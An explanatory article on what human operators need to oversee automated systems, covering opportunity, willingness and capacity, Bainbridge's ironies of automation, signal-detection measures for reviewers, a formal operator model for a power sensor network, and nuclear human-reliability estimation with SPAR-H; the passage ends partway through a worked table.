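# Conditions for Effective Human Oversight of Automated Systems

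## What a person needs in order to oversee a machine

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system, and intervening when needed, to reduce harm. The person who does this, the operator, may be a pilot, a control-room engineer, a benefits official, a doctor or a programmer. The system may run on artificial intelligence or on a few fixed rules. Lawmakers and companies rely on operators to catch the system's mistakes. But in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

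A supermarket employee who looks after the self-checkout machines can be in this position. One shopper's yoghurt will not scan, another needs an age check, and a third puts an unscanned bottle of wine in a bag. The employee is present, knows the rules and is willing to step in, but is looking elsewhere. The University of Leicester surveyed more than 6,000 such workers, and The Grocer reported that 84% thought one to six machines per person the best ratio, while 38% had seven or more. Close to two-thirds felt overwhelmed and said they could cope only when the store was not busy. Most (59%) usually worked alone, according to ECR Retail Loss' *What do self-checkout supervisors think about their job*. These figures record how the workers felt and do not measure how many unscanned items they missed.

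Long Beach, California, responded to similar complaints with a staffing rule. Since September 2025, larger food stores and drugstores there have had to assign an employee to monitor the self-checkouts continuously, according to CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* (2025). LAist's *Long Beach first in nation to impose new check-out lane rules* reports that they need one employee for every three machines. The rule limits how many machines each worker has to watch and doesn't require more skill or goodwill from the worker.

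### Opportunity, willingness and capacity

The checkout worker lacks *opportunity*, the conditions outside the operator that make intervention possible, such as time, information, access to the controls, authority and freedom from other tasks. Other operators have opportunity but still fail because they lack willingness or capacity. *Willingness* is the operator's present disposition to act, which depends on attention, fatigue, stress, motives and incentives. *Capacity* is the operator's fairly stable skill and knowledge for the task. Eskins and Sanders devised this division for computer security in *The Multiple-Asymmetric-Utility System Model*, where they called capacity "capability". Cámara, Moreno and Garlan later built it into a formal model of an operator in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*.

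An operator needs all three, and plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members had no opportunity to use whatever expertise they had. Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, had the power and the understanding to stop a mistaken debt notice. But their managers set volume targets, and many employees passed notices on without a proper review. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers who received risk scores for partner violence reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them. The EDPS presents all of these as failures of oversight,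 but they are case histories, and nobody ran the same schemes with better-placed reviewers to see how many errors they would have caught.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists measures an organisation can take against such failures. A dozen of the factors behind these measures fit fairly naturally under the three conditions, although the EDPS does not use those conditions itself.

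| Factor | Condition | A measure on the EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Opportunity | Realistic timeframes for each review |
| Information | Opportunity | Confidence scores and plain-language reasons beside each output |
| Working controls | Opportunity | Override buttons within easy reach |
| Authority | Opportunity | A task description that states the power to override |
| Workload | Opportunity, or willingness | A maximum quota per shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
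| Fatigue | Willingness | "Cool-down" periods after demanding decisions |
| Habituation | Willingness | Rotation across tasks |
| Fear of blame | Willingness | Power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal |
| Incentives | Willingness | Error detection as one of the organisation's performance indicators |
| Training | Capacity | Exercises built on known failures |
| Domain knowledge | Capacity | A list of the competences that each role requires |
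| Practice | Capacity | Periodic tests of the operator's decisions without the system |

Authors divide these conditions differently, partly because a factor such as workload can affect more than one of them. In the model of Cámara and colleagues, an operator who is busy with something else has no opportunity, but "load" is also among the things that lower willingness. An operator watching seven machines has no time to look at an eighth, and after an hour is also less inclined to look at anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) groups authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation under "oversight capability", and treats the availability of a workable intervention separately. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, whose account many later authors use, have four conditions instead of three.

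What a report means by a failure of "capability" depends on how its author defines the term. A practical test is to imagine a fresh and equally skilled person in the same position. If that person would also fail, the problem is opportunity, and neither encouragement nor training will fix it. The test is rough because the conditions affect each other. ECR Retail Loss found that checkout workers with more training were more likely to feel they could cope with their workload, which suggests that skill can partly make up for a lack of time.

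### Approving, watching and reviewing

Operators also differ in how they are involved in the machine's actions. In what engineers call a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person takes part in the process itself, often by approving each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person observes and steps in only when needed. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) uses both terms in this sense. A person may also review decisions afterwards, by reading a sample of them or hearing an appeal.

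What happens when the operator does nothing matters a good deal. If each action needs approval, work stops until the operator responds, which creates constant pressure to say yes. An operator who only watches has to notice a problem in time, because the system carries on unless someone intervenes. Someone who reviews decisions afterwards has more time and can compare many cases, which is sometimes the only way to see a problem. Gaube and colleagues give the example of unfairness between groups, which is seldom visible in a single decision. But by the time of the review the decisions have taken effect, which is why the EDPS regards oversight during operation as the kind with the greatest consequences.

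In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for what people do before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance. "Oversight" is commonly used for both, including by Gaube and colleagues, but the distinction is useful because a good audit does not stop an accident in progress. Manheim and Homewood also point out that the labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line is a human in the loop if the line includes the inspection, and an outside overseer if it does not. Neither label guarantees that the person has much influence, since some organisations include someone only to satisfy a formal requirement, in a process that nobody designed to accommodate that person's judgement.

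### Four ways to lose the thread

Research on automation has produced four terms for what happens to the operator's attention and judgement.

*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Even a skilled operator can lack it after being busy with something else. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of automated driving in which Biondi and colleagues report that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control.

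*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. An official who reads "high risk" on a screen and then looks through the file for reasons to agree shows this bias, even though the decision is formally the official's. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

*Complacency* is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. A complacent operator hardly looks at the output, unlike a biased official, who looks at it but gives it too much weight. Saghafian and colleagues, following the researcher Mica Endsley, describe an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it and become less able to intervene when it fails.

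*Vigilance decrement* is people's tendency to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited Mackworth's experiments to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

### Bainbridge's argument

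The half-hour limit is part of Bainbridge's larger argument about how automation affects the operators who remain. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, with the easy parts removed. Operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over themselves.

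Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again after a long spell of watching an automatic controller. Such an operator may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Because operators usually need to take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than average at a time when their own has declined.

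People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants still had skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire. This loss of skill through automation is now called *deskilling*. Situation awareness also takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and has to decide on minimal information.

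Monitoring is harder than it may look. If people cannot watch for rare faults, an alarm system must do so, and then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a worse difficulty in expecting the operator to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called this task impossible, since the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

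That last step is the paper's strongest and narrowest claim. It concerns decisions that a programmer can specify completely and for which human judgement is not good enough. Much oversight does not involve such decisions. The checkout worker who sees wine go into a bag only has to notice something the machine's sensors missed, not calculate better than the machine. The points about lost practice and slow orientation apply more widely. However, Bainbridge's paper is a five-page essay based on a modest number of earlier studies, and it does not estimate how fast skills fade or how much practice would preserve them.

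"Ironies of Automation" suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

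Bainbridge and the EDPS differ on whether to introduce artificial faults. The EDPS recommends that organisations regularly plant simulated anomalies and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as this harms neither the operators' performance nor the people affected. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failures artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. This objection is somewhat weaker if operators learn afterwards which faults were tests.

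### Failing to see and failing to object

Planted errors also help to show *why* an operator misses things. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) approaches this question through signal detection theory, a way of analysing how people tell a signal from noise. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms, with the operator collecting cues that something is wrong until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in.

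Suppose that a benefits agency's computer drafts 1,000 letters, and that 100 of them contain an error. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read the whole batch. Ana flags 50 of the faulty letters and 18 of the 900 sound ones. Ben also flags 50 of the faulty letters, but 270 of the sound ones. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real problems that a reviewer flags, and it is 0.50 for both. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of harmless cases that a reviewer flags by mistake: 0.02 for Ana and 0.30 for Ben. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of different things:

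d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The first measure, d', is *sensitivity*, or how well the reviewer tells faulty letters from sound ones. A d' of 0 means the reviewer does no better than chance. The second, c, is the *criterion*, or how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting. A c of 0 is neutral, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards letting letters pass. In this standard form, the measures assume that the evidence from sound and from faulty letters follows two bell curves of equal width.

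| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Ana and Ben both miss half of the errors, for different reasons. Ana can tell the letters apart quite well but hesitates to reject them. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, she would catch about 85 errors but also raise about 137 false alarms. Ben sees little difference between the letters and would have to flag roughly 70% of the sound ones to catch as many errors. Urging him to be stricter would mostly produce delays. Training, more time per letter, or a screen that shows the applicant's file next to the draft might help. A low d' can reflect a lack of capacity in Ben or a lack of opportunity in his job, so it isn't enough to determine which of these he needs.

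Ana's high criterion seems to reflect how willing she is to flag a letter, and the agency might ask what consequences reviewers face for flagging one wrongly. Her criterion may also be reasonable, because when errors are rare and each false alarm delays someone's rent money, a careful reviewer should want good evidence before objecting. The number c measures a reviewer's leaning toward or against flagging, and whether that leaning is a fault depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

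Counting interventions can mislead. The EDPS mentions override frequency as a possible performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. Ana objected 68 times and Ben 320 times, so a manager who took objections as a sign of diligence would prefer Ben, who can barely tell a good letter from a bad one.

The formulas also fail for a reviewer who approves everything. H and F are then both zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d' is undefined. An expert who is afraid to object and someone who cannot read the letters could both produce this record. To distinguish them, the agency could have the reviewer judge a batch with known errors in a private test, where objecting delays nobody and has no consequences for the reviewer.

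## A mathematical model of an operator in a power company's sensor network

A private test with known errors can show whether a reviewer lacks skill or is afraid to object, but only once somebody has the job. Engineers would like to know earlier, while they are still deciding whether a system should depend on a person. An *OWC model* is meant to predict an operator's chance of success by assigning numbers to the operator's opportunity, willingness and capability and combining them.

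### From computer security to wind farms

*The Multiple-Asymmetric-Utility System Model* (Eskins and Sanders, 2011) treats people and computers as one "cyber-human system". Models of computer security at the time generally left people out or gave them fixed behaviours that did not depend on the system around them. The paper classifies the system's elements by how they affect a person's opportunity, willingness and capability to do a particular task. It also explicitly models *human decision points*, where the outcome depends on what someone decides. For example, an employee who sees a message asking to restart their computer for a security update can agree or dismiss it.

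*Modeling human decision points in complex systems* (Eskins, 2013) developed this into a formal method, the Human-Influenced Task-Oriented Process (HITOP), with several ways to calculate the probability of each decision. *Human-aware Science of Security* (Bashir, Keefe and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method assumes that people tend to maximise "local utilities" and that their willingness to take a security measure is related to these utilities. The employee may have a deadline in ten minutes and a good reason to postpone the update, even if installing it would be better for the company.

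Cámara, Moreno and Garlan applied the three conditions to self-adaptive systems, which are programs that monitor themselves and change their own setup when a fault occurs or demand rises. Such a program can sometimes choose between making a repair itself and asking a person to do it, and the model is meant to show which is better. The model covers only part of human oversight, because the software detects the problem and requests help. The operator only has to carry out the intervention, without having to notice the problem or judge whether the software is right.

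### Two ways to add a processing node

The Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), made by Critical Software, collects readings from sensors on wind towers, solar panels and other equipment belonging to renewable power producers. Computers called processor nodes request data from these devices and send it to a database. The process that makes a request can do nothing else until the device answers or a time limit expires, and this waiting is the main bottleneck. When new devices join the network and the active nodes are full, DCAS needs another node.

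The software can add a node automatically by switching on one that is already in place and attaching the new devices to it. A human operator has more ways to spread the load because they can also move devices that belong to other nodes, which the software cannot do. The operator works out which devices fit on a running node and which need the new one, restarts any node whose devices have changed, and sets up the new node. Cámara and colleagues put the benefit of the operator's method at 150 extra requests a second, compared with 80 for the automatic method. Each method adds one dollar an hour to running costs.

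The automatic method has 10 seconds, after which the software checks whether any devices still lack a node. The human method has 50 seconds and begins with a text message telling an operator which node to deploy. If devices still lack a node after the 50 seconds, the software falls back on the automatic method.

To compare the methods, Cámara and colleagues give the system a score, or *utility*, at each moment:

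U = 0.8 × (requests per second ÷ maximum requests per second) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes ÷ maximum nodes)

The first part of the utility rewards performance and the second rewards low cost, with four times as much weight on performance. For example, a site that can process at most 1,000 requests a second, currently processes 600, and has two of its five nodes running has a utility of 0.600. A third node raises this to 0.624 if the software adds it, and to 0.680 if an operator does. Whether the operator's better result is worth waiting for depends on how likely the operator is to achieve it.

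### Three functions for one operator

Opportunity, O, is all or nothing:

O = 1 if the operator is on site and not busy, and 0 otherwise

At 0 the software cannot use the human method. Willingness, W, falls in a straight line as stress, S, rises from 0 to a maximum, which is 10 in this case:

W = (maximum stress − S) ÷ maximum stress

Capability, C, depends on training, T, which runs from 0 to 1:

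C = 1 if T is above 0.8
C = T if T is between 0.4 and 0.8
C = T ÷ 3 if T is below 0.4

An operator who has the opportunity then succeeds with probability

p = W × C

Reliability engineers usually use the opposite quantity, the human error probability, which is the estimated chance that an operator fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Three imaginary operators illustrate how the formulas work.

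| Operator | Training | Stress | Willingness | Capability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Eva | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Eva is completely calm, but this hardly helps because her training is so poor. Carla's training counts as perfect, so any failure of hers comes from stress. An operator needs all the conditions at once, so the model multiplies their values, and a zero for any of them makes success impossible.

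The capability function has odd jumps. An operator whose training score rises from 0.39 to 0.40 becomes three times as capable, but a further rise to 0.41 makes almost no difference. Real skill is unlikely to grow like this. Cámara and colleagues designed the function to penalise poor training and reward good training, and did not fit it to data on anyone's performance.

### Whether the software should ask

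Assuming that each method takes its full window, we can calculate the imaginary site's total utility over 200 seconds. With the automatic method, the site spends 10 seconds at 0.600 and 190 seconds at 0.624, for a total of 124.6. If an operator succeeds, the site spends 50 seconds at 0.600 and 150 seconds at 0.680, for a total of 132.0. If the operator fails, the automatic node starts to help only after 60 seconds, and the total is 123.4.

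A failed attempt thus scores 1.2 points less than automating at once, while a successful one scores 7.4 more, so the site should ask anyone whose chance of success is above about 0.14. That includes Carla (an expected total of 130.3) and Dan (126.0), even though Dan fails seven times out of ten, but not Eva (124.2).

Cámara and colleagues do this for a more detailed model using a *stochastic game*, in which players take turns and the effect of a move can depend on chance. One player is the system, including its operator, and its goal is to maximize utility. The other is the environment, meaning everything the system cannot control, and its goal is to keep utility low. For example, the system may message the operator. After the time allowed for the operator to act, the new node works with probability p; otherwise, the attempt has failed.

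A program called a *probabilistic model checker* then solves the game. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes probabilistic model checking as automated formal reasoning about systems under uncertainty, extended with ideas from game theory. The checker covers every situation the game can reach, each defined by variables such as the time, the request rate, the number of active nodes, and whether the operator is busy.

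It is easiest to picture the calculation running backwards. When time is up there are no moves left, so the remaining utility is zero. One step earlier, the checker can work out what each of the system's moves is worth by averaging over the chance outcomes, and keep the best one. Where it is the environment's turn, it assumes the most harmful move. Repeated back to the start, this gives the highest total that the system can secure against any behaviour of the environment. In the notation of the tool, PRISM-games, the question is

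⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ R max=? [F t = MAX_TIME]

Here "sys" is the system player, R is the accumulated utility, and the expression in square brackets means the run continues until time is up. Each combination of training and stress needs its own run of the checker.

This best guaranteed utility is an average over chance, so a single run can still go badly. The guarantee is also weaker than the idea of a hostile opponent suggests, because the environment in this model only advances the clock. Cámara and colleagues kept the environment simple for illustration and mention that network delay could be added. As the model stands, the result is the expected utility of the system's best plan when the environment never interferes.

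### How much the choice gains

Cámara and colleagues calculated the total utility over 200 units of time for different combinations of operator training and stress. The automatic method yielded 112.75 in every combination, since it does not depend on the operator. Asking the operator first yielded more than 140 when the operator was fully trained and free of stress, and less than the automatic method when training was poor or stress was very high. Across all combinations, asking the operator first averaged 114.66. Software that chose the better method for each combination averaged 118.17, and asked the operator first in 45.12% of combinations.

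It never picked an operator with training below 0.4, however calm, or one with stress above 8, however well trained. Training and stress affect the outcome only through p, so these limits place the break-even chance of success between 0.13, the chance for a calm operator with training just below 0.4, and 0.2, the chance for a fully trained operator with a stress level of 8. Dan's chance of 0.3 is above that range.

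Calling on an operator who will probably fail can be reasonable here because failure only slows data collection for about a minute. The automatic method then takes over, and Cámara and colleagues assume that it always works. The low threshold depends on failure doing little harm and the fallback being reliable, so an operator like Dan would be a very poor choice as the last defence against an accident.

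Cámara and colleagues report that choosing between the automatic and human methods gives an average improvement of 8.93, which they describe as 7.94% over the automatic method and 7.81% over the human one. This figure cannot be the average gain over both methods, because their averages differ by 1.91. A footnote explains that the improvement for each combination is measured against whichever method is worse there.

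Suppose that in some state, asking the operator would earn 105 and automation would earn 112.75. Choosing automation counts as an improvement of 7.75, even though a company that always automates would gain nothing. Only a company that picked the wrong method every time would gain the full 8.93. The reported averages are more useful for comparison.

| What the company does now | Average utility | Gain from choosing by operator state |
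|---|---|---|
| Always automates | 112.75 | 5.42 (4.8%) |
| Always asks the operator first | 114.66 | 3.51 (3.1%) |
| Always picks the worse method | 109.24 | 8.93 (8.2%) |

Choosing between the operator and the automatic method still beats always using either one, but the gain over the automatic method is only about three-fifths of the percentage the paper reports, and the gain over the operator about two-fifths. These corrected gains are also averages over a grid that counts an untrained, panicking operator as much as a calm expert, and a power company's staff are probably not spread evenly across it. If all its operators had training above 0.8, the software would ask them at every stress level up to 8. If all had training below 0.4, it would never ask, and the gain over automation would be zero. The 45.12% figure therefore applies to the grid and does not predict how often a real control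 centre would need its staff.

### What the results depend on

Cámara and colleagues did not test the model on people. They assumed the curves for willingness and capability, and planned live experiments to validate their results. Even if the calculations are correct, the results depend on the assumed curves.

The results also provide little evidence about opportunity, the first of the three conditions. In the code that Cámara and colleagues published, the operator starts each run on site and available, and the experimental grid varies only training and stress. The results therefore show when to ask an available operator, but not what the company loses when the only qualified person is on the other side of a wind farm. Treating opportunity as a yes-or-no condition also hides differences in time and information. The human method takes the same time whoever carries it out, so an expert is more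 likely to succeed than a beginner but is never faster.

The model's treatment of willingness is also too simple. Only stress lowers it, so an operator with no stress has a willingness of 1. But an operator may have no stress because nothing has happened for hours, and Mackworth's experiments, which Bainbridge cited, suggest that attention is then at its worst. The text message helps because the operator does not have to spot the problem, though someone roused from a long quiet spell may not start work with a willingness of 1.

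Multiplying willingness by capability assumes that the two are independent. Dan is willing 50% of the time and able 60% of the time, so under this assumption he succeeds 30% of the time. He could succeed up to 50% of the time if he tends to be willing when he is able, or as little as 10% if he is mostly willing when he is unable. The break-even chance lies inside this range, so whether the software should ask him can depend on the assumption of independence alone.

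There is reason to expect an operator's stress to be connected with both training and the difficulty of the incident. Training may make the same emergency less stressful, much as better-trained checkout workers felt more able to cope. An incident that frightens the operator may also be harder to fix than usual. The two effects could differ considerably in size, and only data from real operators would show how much each matters.

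Cámara and colleagues also assume that the operator and the system have the same objective. They model the two as a single player in the game, so the operator never has a reason to refuse. This leaves out much of what Eskins and Sanders had included. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have motives that conflict with policy, and they propose modeling operators as separate players in later work.

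Even this mild case could involve a conflict. When an operator near the end of a shift gets a message about a tedious job, ignoring it is tempting because the operator knows that the software will do the job, somewhat less well, if nothing happens for 50 seconds. This fallback makes it easier for the company to ask and easier for the operator not to respond, but the model includes only the effect on the company.

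The model also holds training constant for the whole run, which is reasonable over a few minutes but not over a few years. Software that follows the model will never ask Eva to add a node, so she gets no practice at it and her training cannot rise above 0.3. Under the model, each decision not to ask her is correct. Bainbridge's argument about deskilling applies directly, and a company that used such a model would have to arrange practice separately.

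### Explanations and advance alerts

In later work, the same group mostly studied what the system could do to make an operator more useful. In a 2016 book chapter, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, they argued that the decision to involve operators should itself adapt, because training, attention and ability differ between people and can change in the same person. Their experiments showed that the outcome can also vary with a business's preferences and how it involves its operators.

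Explaining what the software is doing may help an operator act well, but it takes time. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) built a formal method for deciding when an explanation is worth the delay. Their example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. In *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, Garlan and Schmerl (2020) report that whether to explain depends on the operator's capability and the resources needed to produce the explanation, and that the operator may also make a bad judgement.

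At the imaginary power site, whether an explanation is worth giving depends on the operator's capability. Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds and raises Dan's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. His expected total rises from 126.0 to 126.6, so the explanation is just worth giving. Carla has less to learn from it, and if her chance rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, her expected total falls from 130.3 to 129.6. Always requiring an explanation for every operator would therefore make the system slightly worse when Carla uses it.

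Warning operators that a task is coming can also help them. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) models these alerts using research into human attention. An alert lets people turn their attention to the task and understand its context before they have to start. This addresses situation awareness, which the 2015 formulas leave out. The model allows for operators who ignore the alert and for differences in training, and calculates when to send one and in what form. The paper's example is a delivery task that people and robots share.

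*A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* adds personality traits to the factors that determine how much to explain, and demonstrates the idea with a computer game called Grid. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to full oversight. Its operator supervises the system's decisions, may override questionable ones, and checks for problems the system does not detect. Explanations for this kind of operator have to improve judgement as well as the ability to carry out a request. The paper evaluates its method on a realistic industrial control system.

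### The search for evidence

All these models need numbers for things that are hard to observe. The 2015 software would need a way to determine that Dan's stress is 5 and not 7, which Cámara and colleagues do not describe. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) treat a person's attention and understanding as hidden. Their system, COMPASS, estimates both from the person's feedback and other signs during use, and adjusts the tone, detail and structure of its explanations accordingly. Their study with 32 participants gave first insights into how people perceive the different explanations, but did not test whether willingness multiplied by capability predicts success at a task.

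Eskins and Sanders's line of research also lacked data. In 2015 Bashir and colleagues had not yet evaluated how accurately HITOP represented human decisions. They planned to do so with a model of a nuclear power plant affected by the Stuxnet computer worm. In January 2016, Sanders, Bashir and colleagues reported in *Data-Driven Model-Based Decision-Making* that they were building prototypes of a tool to help collect data for validating such models. They had already placed one of their earlier models within a psychological theory of deterrence and found shortcomings in how the model captured users' behaviour.

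*Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System* (Cámara, 2026) extended the approach to teams of programmers and AI agents. At each stage of a task, the model calculates whether to let the agents continue alone or bring in a person, a specialist agent or an independent check. Cámara found situations in which a person should review the finished work even though it has passed every technical test, because otherwise the team gradually stops understanding its own software. The 2015 model did not include this benefit. But all the probabilities and costs are again invented, and experiments with human developers are again only planned.

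There seems to be no published test of the three original formulas on real operators, though one would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could give people with different amounts of training the node task on a simulator, vary the pressure, and count how many finish correctly within 50 seconds. If people like Dan succeeded six times out of ten, the formula would be wrong by a factor of two. The software would still be right to ask them, since both the predicted and actual success rates would be well above the break-even point. An error of the same size would matter much more for an operator like Eva, because the software would ask her if her chance of success were 0.2 but not if it were 0.1.

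## Nuclear control rooms: estimating whether operators will act in time

Nuclear engineers regularly run the kind of simulator test that nobody seems to have run on the OWC formulas. Their industry probably has the most developed way of checking operators before relying on them. It developed these checks partly in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the state of a reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Before licensing a plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now reviews how the company has planned its operators' work.

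The reviewers use the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), usually called NUREG-0711. It covers twelve parts of a company's programme, including staffing, displays, procedures, training and the monitoring of operators' performance once the plant is running. It is guidance; binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The 2012 revision was still the newest the NRC listed in April 2025.

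### Listing the actions that safety depends on

A company first lists its "important human actions". It finds some through a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates how likely various chains of failures are to end in an accident. The part that covers people's mistakes is called *human reliability analysis*. The company also goes through the accident analyses required for its licence and picks out every human action their results depend on. If a single software fault could disable several digital controls at once, the company must also identify any human action that would replace them.

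An action that the accident analyses depend on stays on the list even if the risk assessment shows that its estimated effect on risk is small. This partly protects the list against bad probability estimates.

The NRC also expects companies to include the less visible work of oversight, such as monitoring automatic functions, noticing when they degrade or fail, and taking over by hand. Reviewers look at each person's whole job as well as the separate tasks, because a task that is easy by itself may be impossible alongside several others. Paperwork also counts if it makes the plant harder to monitor.

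### Comparing the time available with the time required

In many reactors, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes in each steam generator and boils the clean water around them. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the clean side, and the crew have to work out which generator is leaking and close it off. The time available is how long they have before the damaged generator overfills, which engineers calculate from the plant's physical behaviour. Suppose it is 60 minutes.

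To estimate the time required, analysts break the response into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump. They must include thinking time. They can assume only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident. If the job needs more people than the shift has, they add the time it takes to call in the extra staff. The estimates can come from interviews, past events, mock-ups, software models or expert panels. When the estimates rely on expert judgement, the NRC expects the company to use techniques that reduce bias.

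In this example, a typical crew needs 25 minutes to identify the leaking generator and 4 minutes to close it off. The company adds a margin, which it chooses and has to justify. With a margin of 5 minutes, the crew needs 34 of the 60 minutes available, so the action passes. The comparison is reliable only if the estimate of the time required is accurate. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that estimate was an assumption about how fast pilots respond.

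### Estimating the chance of failure with SPAR-H

A typical crew has the opportunity to deal with the burst tube, but the comparison does not show how often crews would fail. Analysts estimate this with a method such as SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the NRC published in August 2005. Later NRC guidance for the agency's own risk analysts divides the method into five steps: deciding whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rating the conditions, calculating the human error probability, adjusting for earlier failures, and applying a minimum value.

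SPAR-H gives diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do about it, a base error probability of 0.01, and carrying out an action a base of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight *performance shaping factors*, and each rating has a multiplier that makes failure more likely if it is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The table gives the range of multipliers for a plant at power and sorts the factors under the three conditions, which SPAR-H does not use.

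| Factor | Condition | Multipliers for diagnosis | Multipliers for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Opportunity | 0.01 to 10, or certain failure | 0.01 to 10, or certain failure |
| Complexity | Opportunity | 0.1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Procedures | Opportunity | 0.5 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Displays and controls | Opportunity | 0.5 to 50 | 0.5 to 50 |
| Work processes | Opportunity, or willingness | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 |
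| Stress | Willingness | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Willingness | 1 to 5, or certain failure | 1 to 5, or certain failure |
| Experience and training | Capacity | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 |

Complexity counts as opportunity here because a fresh, equally skilled person would face the same difficulty. Work processes include communication and management support, which affect what operators know, and safety culture, which affects what they are inclined to do.

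Most of the factors concern opportunity, and so do the largest multipliers. A misleading display multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 50, and poor training multiplies it by 10. This weighting may be reasonable for licensed operators, who have all passed the same kind of examination, but it would be strange for a workplace where untrained people use excellent displays. The willingness factors omit a good deal, including boredom and an operator's reluctance to shut down a plant that is earning money.

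The basic calculation multiplies everything together:

P = N × M

Here N is the base probability and M is the product of the eight multipliers. If three or more multipliers are above 1, the analyst uses a corrected formula, which keeps the result below 1:

P = (N × M) ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

### Two crews and a burst tube

The first crew is very well trained and has the full 60 minutes. The analyst can allot 40 minutes to diagnosis, which typically takes 25, and 20 minutes to an action that takes 4. In SPAR-H, both count as ample time, and each has a multiplier of 0.1. The second crew is poorly trained and under high stress, and a larger leak leaves it only 35 minutes, which counts as normal time. All other factors are normal for both crews.

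| Crew and task | Base | Time | Stress | Training | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crew, diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| First crew, action | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
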